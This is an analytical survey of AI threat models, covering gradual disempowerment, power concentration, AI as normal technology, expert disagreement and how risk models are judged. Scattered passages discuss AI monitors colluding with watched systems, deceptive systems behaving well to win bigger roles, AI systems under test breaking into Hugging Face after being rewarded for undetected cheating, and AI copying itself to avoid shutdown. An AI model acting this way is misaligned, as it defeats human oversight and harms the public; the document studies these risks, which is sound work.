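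Kulveit and colleagues give no dates, though they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 40% chance that humanity will cede control to AI between 2030 and 2040 in a way that leads to extinction. They suggest tracking measures such as labour's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. In one illustration they include, wages grow at first and collapse only shortly before full automation. The next few years could therefore bring higher pay and contented voters even if the threat model is right, which makes it hard to test early. The threat model would be less plausible if AI systems did a large part of all work for years while labour's share of income and voters' influence held steady.

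In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that such accounts leave out most of what sociologists know about conflict. He complains that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes the risk worse, and so depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, people respond to what they expect AI to do, and can respond before it happens. Bank customers can ruin a sound bank in the same way, by withdrawing their money because they expect it to fail. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI, possibly before the AI arrives.

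Kulveit and colleagues explain why they doubt people would notice the problem and stop it. They expect companies that profit from replacing workers to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and they expect protest to lose its force as the state needs fewer people. They support some limits, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that adopt them give up economic benefits.

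This is a good explanation of why late resistance might fail, but a weaker one of why early resistance would, because workers, voters and soldiers will still have most of their leverage when jobs first disappear. So a lot depends on whether people object while they still can, and a long period of rising wages would make early resistance less likely. Jedlička's argument shows that the path is much less predictable than a steady decline, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

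### Power in a few hands

Gradual disempowerment could eventually leave no one in charge, not even the people who profited from it at first. In the concentration-of-power threat model, by contrast, a small group keeps firm control of its AI systems and uses them to dominate everyone else. Better alignment doesn't necessarily help, because such a group needs AI systems that reliably do what their owner wants.

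The 2026 Windows on Theory blog essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* takes this danger especially seriously. The blogger, who has ties to OpenAI and Harvard but writes in a personal capacity, imagines a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter", made up of AI systems that a government uses against its political opponents and that won't leak, resign or blow the whistle. The law offers limited protection because legislators didn't anticipate AI that can identify anonymous people or make high-stakes decisions about millions of people. Courts and legislatures have also adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive branch, so they may be unable to keep the executive in check.

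A small group could also gain power through wealth, if AI makes most people's labour worthless and leaves a permanent underclass. The blogger doesn't think this could last in a democracy, because AI is one of the few issues that unite American voters on both sides, who dislike it. That supports Jedlička's point about resistance. But the argument holds only if democracy survives, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same economic change to weaken democracy.

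People who worry about misuse and people who worry about concentrated power often disagree about who should have access to the best AI systems. If the danger is a terrorist using a chatbot, it makes sense for a company to admit only people it trusts, because fewer users means fewer potential attackers. But if the company and the government decide who is trustworthy, they can keep the best systems for themselves and their friends, while a newspaper or an opposition party that wants to investigate them has to use worse ones.

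The Windows on Theory blogger therefore wants the press, ordinary citizens and official watchdogs to have strong AI systems, and wants safety restrictions to be narrow and aimed at specific, measurable risks. AI could be an unusually good inspector. Officials can't hide wrongdoing from it by handing over too many documents to read, and people could show it more secrets than they would show a human because they can erase its memory afterwards. This openness has limits, since the blogger also wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China and accepts that export controls can give them some time.

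The most serious difficulty is that wide access also helps attackers. An audit office with an excellent AI system is some protection against tyranny, but a terrorist group with the same system might start a pandemic. In cybersecurity, the blogger expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers, because it makes software cheaper to fix and could give a small hospital the equivalent of round-the-clock security staff, although attackers may adopt it sooner. The blogger is less sure about biological weapons. Open-weight systems keep improving, so restrictions can only delay attackers' access, and governments should use that time to develop rapid vaccines, detect outbreaks early and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

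Buying time is still a good reason to restrict access, especially if the defences aren't ready. The reply is less convincing where the blogger suggests that defenders will often win if "good actors" have more computing power than bad ones. In the concentration-of-power threat model, the bad actor may be the government or company with the most computing power.

The conflict is also smaller for some kinds of access than for others. A parliament's auditors could use a company's best AI system through a monitored account, which would hardly help a terrorist. Open-weight releases are a harder case because nobody can monitor or withdraw them, which could help a terrorist but also keeps a government's critics from being cut off.

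Some people hope instead that AI systems will refuse to take part in a power grab. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants its AI to have, includes a section on this. The Windows on Theory blogger shares the intention but expects the approach to fail, because an AI system in a classified environment has too little information about the world to tell whether its task is part of a coup, and because armed forces will want systems whose behaviour they can predict. The blogger also thinks that it is undemocratic for companies to build AI systems that decide for themselves when to leak state secrets.

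The alternative, using AI to monitor other AI, works only if the monitors don't collude with the systems they watch. The blogger thinks the monitors can be trusted for now because current misalignment is "bounded", meaning that AI systems misread a task or go too far in carrying it out, but don't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. If Cotra's account of training is right, misalignment may not stay bounded as AI systems become more capable. So whether this remedy for concentrated power works depends partly on who is right about loss of control.

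Over the next few years, one would expect governments to ask for AI systems that refuse fewer requests in classified work, and executive branches to adopt AI faster than their overseers. The danger of a takeover by a small group would be smaller if legislatures, courts and journalists kept pace. If AI turns out very badly, though, the blogger's guess is a "hot mess" with many causes, close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, rather than such a takeover.

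### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" allows for enormous change. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They disagree with the loss-of-control researchers mostly about how fast AI will transform society and whether people will stay in charge.

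Their argument about speed separates methods, applications and adoption. Methods, such as large language models, can improve very quickly. Applications, the products people build with those methods, take longer to develop if mistakes have serious consequences. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar loop, in which better technology produced better data and better data improved the technology, but they needed more than two decades because they had to keep each round safe on real roads.

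Tests of a method can also be a poor guide to how well an application will work. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed highly accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, the tool missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

Adoption is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and reorganised the work. Prospect magazine gives an example from medicine. Geoffrey Hinton once said that people should stop training radiologists, a prediction he has since withdrawn. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250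 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than when he said it.

If this is right, an intelligence explosion in AI research wouldn't immediately transform the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if progress in methods becomes arbitrarily fast. So they could accept that *r* is well above 1 and still expect economic change to take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their case for human control by distinguishing capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing. Loss-of-control researchers mostly try to give a very powerful AI system the right aims, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop any AI system from becoming that powerful. They would use audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, reversible actions, and permissions limited to what a task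 requires. They expect companies to want such controls, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They also expect supervising AI systems and specifying their tasks to become a growing part of people's jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the paperclip story because people would stop using a robot that stole paperclips when asked to get them "as quickly as possible" long before they put it in charge of a factory. This is a good answer to the worry about over-literal AI systems, but a weaker one for deceptive systems, which would behave well in minor jobs to get major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect it. Loss-of-control researchers hope for the same tools but are much less confident that they will work in time.

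Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They oppose "nonproliferation", their term for policies that restrict who can have powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight releases. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need increasingly intrusive measures to enforce the restrictions. They also argue that restrictions would leave society dependent on a few suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's AI could affect everyone at once, as happened when worms attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

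Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put defences where attackers do their damage than in the AI model itself. An AI system that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but a spam filter can block the fraud whoever wrote it. For biological weapons, they favour controls on materials and equipment. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they acknowledge that some of their policies are a gamble. Open-weight releases and more competition would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. Early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers would help whatever AI turns out to be.

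"AI as Normal Technology" excludes military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. That is a reasonable limit for one essay, but it leaves out a large part of what worries the other researchers here. Kulveit and colleagues' account of government depends heavily on what happens when soldiers become unnecessary, and businesses' reluctance to buy unreliable software would do little to prevent that.

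Narayanan and Kapoor predict that over the next few years, people in high-stakes work will adopt AI slowly and large parts of the economy won't suddenly be automated. They also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These two predictions are easier to test than most claims about AI risk, though not every persuasion experiment would test the second. They point out that someone who gives a £20 bonus to charity after talking to a chatbot may not have acted against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor also found it strange that many people moved towards their view after one disappointing product, GPT-5, since a single release is weak evidence about the long-term course of AI.

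Narayanan and Kapoor have largely kept to this position. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan says "we're not AI skeptics" and repeats that the transformation will take decades. *At a glance* lists their recent essays, including one from June 2026 on why AI hasn't replaced software engineers "and won't", and one from August on why AI agents can't "yet" do open-ended AI research. Others are more dismissive. In November, leevinsel (2026) told historians in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* that people are adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

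In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens replies that slow adoption is evidence about institutions rather than the technology they are adopting. Electricity gave people better tools, but AI may do the thinking itself, which would make electricity a poor comparison. Garry Kasparov made a similar mistake about chess. He was still arguing in 2017 that a person and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone, although the person had had nothing left to contribute since about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor say that machines win at chess because they are fast, and that speed matters much less in most work. But oliviahelens points out that speed isn't the main limit in predicting the shapes of proteins either, and AI is far better than people at that.

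Narayanan and Kapoor answer that when AI makes a task cheap, people move to tasks that it can't yet do, including supervising AI. That works only as long as such tasks exist. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually match the full range of human abilities. If it does, slow adoption delays the problem without solving it. But a delay of several decades would matter a lot for policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to know what comes afterwards. Even oliviahelens considers them "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. The criticism is therefore much stronger against "normal" as a permanent description of AI than against it as a forecast for the next ten years.

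A harder problem for the normal-technology view is that an AI system can do damage before anyone adopts it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks come mainly from deployment, but the AI systems that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. Two writers from environmental policy, who claim no special expertise in AI, gave a sceptical explanation of the incident in Breakthrough Journal. They say that training had rewarded undetected cheating, and that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards and secured the test environment badly. They see little evidence that the systems acted of their own volition, and think human misuse is a far more obvious danger. They also call misalignment an incoherent idea, because people use the word both for an AI system that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and for one that ignores its instructions.

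Their explanation of the break-in is plausible, but it doesn't rule out misalignment. An AI system that learns to cheat because its training rewarded cheating is a standard case of specification gaming, and people can worry about that without believing that machines have a will. The charge of incoherence is also easy to answer by specifying whose intentions the AI system is failing to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that tighter permissions and better isolation, both of which they recommend, might have prevented the incident. But developers would have to apply those precautions to AI systems that nobody outside the company is using yet, and if they don't, slow adoption won't protect outsiders.

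## Why the models differ

People hold different threat models partly because they use words like "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes, partly because they do different jobs, and partly because they make different factual assumptions about AI. They can resolve differences in definitions by agreeing on terms, but they need evidence to resolve differences in factual assumptions. People whose models differ only because of their jobs may not disagree at all.

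### The size of a catastrophe

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, complain that both sides of the debate often use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. When people do give figures, they differ widely. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks, and their examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The experts' figure for deaths is 20,000 times California's, but their figure for money is only 100 times as large.

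On the experts' five-level scale, an attack that killed 60 people would be "substantial", two levels below catastrophic, and a loss of $2 billion would be "severe". California's definition could count both as catastrophes. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm falls between California's and the experts' thresholds for catastrophe on deaths, but above both on financial losses. It is set at thousands of deaths, far below the experts' million, or hundreds of billions of dollars, above their $100 billion.

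Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. They rated severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, raters divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity to show how much harm they expected by 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that they would add "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

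The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if there are no new safeguards. The highest average estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic safeguards, both fell to 12%, and misalignment fell from about 17% to 9%. Environmental harm, unemployment and inequality, and the centralisation of power stayed above 10% even with these safeguards, and no risk fell below 5%.

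Saeri and colleagues warn against reading these percentages as real-world frequencies. The percentages are averages of what experts believe, and small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% threshold. It would also be a mistake to combine them, because the risks aren't independent. For example, a bioweapon made with AI's help could belong to both of the two highest categories. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%, but nobody asked the experts to estimate that combined chance.

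The percentages don't show which kind of catastrophe the experts had in mind, and a 21% chance of a $100 billion loss from cyberattacks is a very different forecast from a 21% chance of a million deaths. The researchers originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. Some experts may have thought mainly about money because it is easier to quantify.

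Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced probability estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The much higher threshold explains part of the difference, but the participants also differed. The Delphi panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. The Delphi study can't show how much of the gap comes from the definition and how much from the panel.

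### Different jobs

The Delphi panel's five most severe risks were dangerous capabilities, competitive races between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks have thresholds related to dangerous capabilities and weapons, but none for the other three. Anthropic worries about races, but a race involves a whole industry, so a safety team can't detect one by testing a single AI system.

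A court can much more easily establish that an incident killed 51 people than that a company has gained too much influence, which helps explain why California's legislators required a single incident. Researchers can study a danger before anyone can test the systems involved or pass a sensible law about them, as Carlsmith did with AI systems that outperform the best humans at science and strategy. But their assumptions can then go unchecked for years.

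One way to tell whether two organisations' threat models differ because of their tasks is to imagine an employee moving from one to the other. An OpenAI employee who moved to the EU's AI Office would have to assess manipulation, because the Code requires it. If she then treated it as a serious risk, the difference would come from the organisations' tasks, but if she still thought it unimportant, she and her new colleagues would disagree about the risk itself.

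A company's role also gives it interests to protect, so its explanations for what its threat model leaves out deserve some scepticism. The Delphi experts thought users and the public were the most vulnerable to AI risks, but gave developers of general-purpose AI and public authorities the most responsibility for reducing them. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer who slows down for safety bears the burden, while most of the benefit goes to others. A company may be truthful when it says it can't measure a risk, but still have little reason to learn how.

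Some critics say that people who work on different dangers compete for attention, and that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as biased software. One version of this argument is that such talk increases the hype and investment around AI. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for this. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors and also made people more worried about AI. Legislators have limited time, though, so two correct threat models can still compete for a place in a bill.

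### How people disagree about the facts

Discussion alone doesn't seem to bring together people with different factual assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 working out why they disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The eleven "concerned" participants were experts in relevant fields, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

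The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Such stubbornness isn't unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that only about 34% of scholars in similar projects clearly reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted.

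Some of the gap comes from the question asked. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover. A permanent takeover that left billions of people alive wouldn't count, although it could satisfy Carlsmith's fifth premise. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The sceptics spread that risk fairly evenly over the period, while the concerned group put most of it before 2100.

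The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and focused on those that would be settled by 2030. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

An invented example shows why a good test can leave such a large gap. A concerned forecaster puts the risk at 20% and the chance that testers will find this ability at 50%. She would raise her risk estimate to 25% if they found it and lower it to 15% if they didn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and the chance of the finding at 10%. He would raise his risk estimate to 0.55% if testers found the ability and lower it to 0.05% if they didn't. If they find it, both estimates rise and the gap between them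 grows from about 20 percentage points to more than 24. If they don't, both estimates fall and the gap shrinks to about 15 points.

The two groups also started from different defaults. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post adds that the concerned group's summary of its position began with the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The choice of default strongly affects the estimated risk. Suppose there are five independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of being met. The probability of a catastrophe is 33% if catastrophe requires all five, but 67% if safety does.

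The disagreement is mostly about what AI will do and why. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI risk between 2018 and 2026. They used several language models to split each argument into its premises and pair optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones. They then looked for "root" disagreements, those that wouldn't disappear if the speakers settled another one first. On existential risk, 40% of the roots concerned causes and effects, 26% forecasts, 19% present or past facts, and 11% values.

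This pattern depends on the topic. When guests discussed AI companions and human relationships, about a third of the disagreements were over values, although that debate was too small to establish a reliable difference from the other topics. Only 26% of the opposing pairs on that topic contradicted each other, compared with 82% on existential risk. Two people who seem to be on opposite sides may therefore hold compatible views. Definitions caused few disagreements about existential risk, but the podcast guests were discussing extinction, which everyone understands and nobody wants. Definitions matter more when a company and a regulator have to decide whether 60 deaths count.

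Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, so the language models seem to have extracted the arguments well. But the podcast is a narrow source, and Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always state the reasoning behind their opinions.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found two clusters of belief among AI experts. Some see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others see advanced AI as an agent that people may be unable to control, and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

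The clusters are less opposed to each other than online arguments suggest. In the survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. The two are consistent, because someone can think a risk is smaller than people claim and still want researchers to work on it.

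Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship that Field also belonged to, so the survey is a poor guide to how many experts hold each view. Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about safety concepts, such as the idea that self-preservation helps with almost any goal. Ignorance might cause complacency, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration studied the arguments for weeks and remained sceptical, so teaching people the concepts probably wouldn't resolve much of the disagreement.

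More data may not settle much if researchers interpret it differently. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces some disputes to ideas about intelligence that researchers rarely state. A researcher who thinks intelligence is one general capacity may see steady improvement across many tests as progress towards superintelligence. One who thinks it is a collection of abilities suited to particular settings may see only better performance on those tests. The first is likely to worry mainly about superintelligence, and the second about various dangers in particular uses of AI. It would help if they agreed on what a result would mean before seeing it.

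### Four cruxes

Four cruxes account for most of the factual disagreement. The participants in the adversarial collaboration named some of the observations in this table, and the others follow from the arguments on each side.

| Crux | What would reassure the more worried side | What would worry the less worried side |
|---|---|---|
| Tool or agent: will AI systems pursue aims that nobody gave them? | Much more capable systems do long, loosely supervised work for years without any sign of such aims | A system seeks power in ordinary use, and continues after its developers have tried to train this out |
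| Fast or slow: how soon after matching people at mental work will AI become the main force in the world? | Ten years after AI matches people at such work, people still run companies and governments | Within a few years of matching people, AI systems do most research, physical work and management |
| Sudden or gradual: will serious warnings come before a disaster? | Failures get worse in small steps, and the remedies for one generation of AI also work on the next | Abilities jump from one generation to the next, and several safeguards fail at once |
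| Correctable or not: can people recover from a serious failure? | Testers repeatedly regain control of highly capable systems that they have set up to resist | A system survives a determined attempt to shut it down, or people keep a harmful one running because they depend on it |

Tests of what an AI system can do don't settle whether it is a tool or an agent. If a system copies itself to another computer when a tester tells it to, it has shown a dangerous ability, but it has also followed an instruction. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, some optimists argued that people design AI, so it won't have the drives that animals evolved. The pessimists' most common argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. In the adversarial collaboration, a demonstration of power-seeking would sway the sceptics more than another theoretical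 argument, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research.

The dispute over speed is mainly about when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date for this was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Yet the two groups gave similar forecasts of AI's capabilities. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Some sceptics thought that to displace humans AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that many tasks would continue to need people. Participants found that progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were weak cruxes, so another benchmark record wouldn't change either side's views much.

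How fast AI develops does not determine whether a disaster would be sudden. A terrorist could use AI to cause a sudden epidemic even if AI were developing slowly, and people could lose influence gradually even if it were developing very quickly. The optimistic AI researcher Yann LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and people to develop countermeasures along the way, as they have with earlier technologies. The pessimistic computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving and eventually to modify themselves. Koçak and colleagues compared the two men's arguments and found that four of their other disagreements depended on whether AI would advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

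LeCun and Yampolskiy also disagree about whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun thinks many good AI systems could contain the damage from a bad one. Yampolskiy says that guaranteeing permanent safety would be like building a perpetual motion machine, because extremely complex software would have to run for a century or more without a bug. A guarantee does seem out of reach, but engineers rarely offer one for anything complicated, and a low enough probability of disaster might be acceptable. Yampolskiy can reply that small annual risks add up when there is no second chance. A 0.1% chance per year of an irreversible failure amounts to about 10% over a century, and 0.01% amounts to about 1%. Tests could help people judge which of those figures is more accurate, though they could not prove that AI will be safe forever.

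### Dominance, extinction and replacement

In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. The dominance doctrine is that whoever first builds superintelligence will control it and gain overwhelming military and economic power. The extinction doctrine is that people will lose control of superintelligence, which will probably lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The replacement doctrine is that AI will take over some or most human tasks without overturning the basic structure of economics and geopolitics.

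The classification depends mainly on two questions: whether superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, and whether its operators could control it. Someone who thinks it is unlikely to arrive soon belongs roughly with the replacement doctrine. Someone who expects it soon belongs with the dominance doctrine if they think its operators could control it, and with the extinction doctrine if they don't. Two people who both expect superintelligence soon can therefore fear opposite outcomes, one that a rival will control it perfectly and the other that nobody will be able to control it.

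Narayanan and Kapoor fit the replacement doctrine fairly well, and Yudkowsky and Soares clearly fit the extinction doctrine. The AI companies are harder to place. Amadori and colleagues say that many company leaders share the dominance doctrine's optimism about controlling superintelligence, but also note that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They cite Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies when discussing dominance, because those policies treat biological and cyber weapons as red lines. But the policies' biological thresholds start with a person who has basic scientific training and a chatbot, which is a very different threat from a superpower disarming its rivals. The thresholds for automated AI research fit better, since AI speeding up its own development is part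 of both the dominance and extinction doctrines.

The legal definitions don't depend on any one doctrine. Someone who holds any of the three doctrines could accept that an AI system might help someone kill 51 people, which is all that California's threshold requires. The EU's Code covers loss of control, but it also lists risks to privacy and the environment for providers to consider, and these don't depend on superintelligence. A regulator can enforce rules like these without deciding which doctrine is right, which is convenient when experts disagree so much.

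Some researchers' threat models also don't fit the doctrines that Amadori and colleagues describe. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk ends in an irreversible collapse, which the replacement doctrine rules out, but it doesn't require the superintelligence that the extinction doctrine assumes. Amadori and colleagues allow for people handing over control gradually. But in their extinction doctrine, the loss of control comes mostly from a failure to solve alignment, while Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if every AI system did what it was told.

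The classification comes from staff at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and at the AI safety company Conjecture. Those affiliations may help explain why two of the three doctrines are about superintelligence and everything less dramatic falls under the third, though they don't make the classification wrong. The paper acknowledges that the boundaries between the doctrines are not sharp and that the replacement doctrine is the most varied. The classification describes the dispute about superintelligence well, but it is a poor guide for a safety team or a regulator, whose most immediate concerns include ordinary criminals with better tools.

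## How the usefulness of a threat model is judged

The obvious way to test a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happens. Insurers can do this for floods because they have records of many floods, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that nobody can show a model is valid without such outcomes, but waiting for them would defeat the model's purpose, which is to help prevent the first catastrophe.

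### What quiet years can show

Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 10%. The probability of three years passing without a catastrophe is about 0.97 (0.99³) if the first figure is right and about 0.73 (0.9³) if the second is. Three such years would therefore favour the lower figure, but only by 1.33 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should then give the lower one a probability of 57%.

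The evidence would take 32 quiet years to reach 20 to 1, or more than 300 if the dispute were between 0.1% and 1%. So sceptics are right that nothing terrible has happened yet, but this is a very weak argument. It is weaker still against people who think the danger begins only with more capable AI systems, since they also expected these years to be quiet.

### Smaller incidents

Three years without a catastrophe may show almost nothing about which threat model is right, but smaller incidents over the same period can show more because there are more of them. In an invented example, a pessimist's threat model implies an average of three serious but contained incidents a year, and an optimist's implies one. Over three years, people count eight. If incidents happen independently, the probability of exactly eight is about 13% on the pessimist's model and 0.8% on the optimist's, so the count favours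 the pessimist's model by about 16 to 1.

The incidents have to lie on the pathway to the catastrophe, though. Eight cases of AI-assisted fraud would be poor evidence about an engineered pandemic, even if someone had predicted them well.

Nuclear power has a good example of a precursor that gave evidence about the pathway to disaster. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large attempt to estimate the probability of a complex disaster by breaking it down into smaller failures. Critics disputed its probabilities, but the study also found that most of the risk came from seemingly minor failures rather than the dramatic ones regulators had concentrated on. Four years later, minor failures led to the accident at Three Mile Island. One accident couldn't confirm the study's probabilities, but it was strong evidence that the study was right to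 emphasize minor failures.

Precursors of an AI catastrophe are harder to count. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* worried that developers publicise good results and keep quiet about failures. Common databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part in an attack, even when another source confirms that it did. As criminals build AI into their ordinary work, researchers will also have fewer attacks made without AI to use as a comparison, and may be able to estimate how much AI helps attackers only by running trials with recruited participants.

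### Standards short of proof

People can't check a whole threat model against outcomes, so they use weaker standards. They ask whether anyone can observe its steps, how many of the possible harms it covers, whether it helps them tell good safeguards from bad ones, how stable its conclusions are, and how accurate its past forecasts have been.

Observable steps are easier to check in cybersecurity, because analysts share a catalogue of attackers' tactics, MITRE ATT&CK, which covers an attack from the first reconnaissance to the final damage. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted real AI-enabled attacks into this catalogue after a year of investigations at Anthropic. They report patterns that challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques shows how dangerous the attacker is. Risk models that rely on this assumption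 need to account for that evidence. No comparable catalogue exists for biological attacks, manipulation or loss of control. Researchers can still test single steps, for example by measuring uplift on one task and comparing the result with the model's estimate. But even if tests confirm every step, they don't show that anyone will want to carry out all of them.

Coverage matters because a risk model that includes only some of the ways to cause harm will tend to underestimate the total, though there is no objective rule for how many scenarios are enough. A model also needs to be specific, since one as vague as "doom happens" covers every possible disaster but rules out nothing.

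A threat model should also help people choose between safeguards. If most would-be bioterrorists fail at growing the pathogen, an AI company should worry more about its system helping with that step than about it helping someone find a published recipe. The DeepMind team made roughly this argument for its detailed consensus threat model. But a mistaken threat model can make the choice of safeguards seem just as clear.

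Analysts test stability by changing a model's inputs within a plausible range. If the result barely changes when one input varies widely, an error in that input matters little. Carlsmith's calculation does badly on this test, because small changes to his premises greatly change the result. If the same factors remain the most important whichever expert supplies the figures, the model is at least coherent. However, a model that left out the main danger could pass all these tests.

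### Ranking safeguards and setting limits

A risk model can be good enough to rank safeguards but too weak to set a threshold. Suppose a model puts the expected damage from some kind of cyberattack at $400 million a year, and safeguards A, B and C would reduce it to $100 million, $200 million and $300 million. If the analysts have missed most of the ways to attack and every true figure is ten times as large, A is still the best choice. But a regulator who had set a limit of $1 billion would have approved an AI system that causes $4 billion of damage a year.

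Ranking is an easier task, but the ranking is correct here only because the error affects every option in the same proportion. If the missing attacks are ones that only C would stop, the model's ranking will be wrong as well.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws a similar distinction. Someone setting a threshold may need cautious assumptions and an upper bound on the risk, while someone deciding which safeguard to fund may need only a lower bound or a general direction. This is one reason the workshop's participants expected to need several models.

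Other industries do set numerical limits. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the US aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for 114,155 years to reach that total. That is too long to test directly, but engineers know how an aircraft's parts work and can test them separately.

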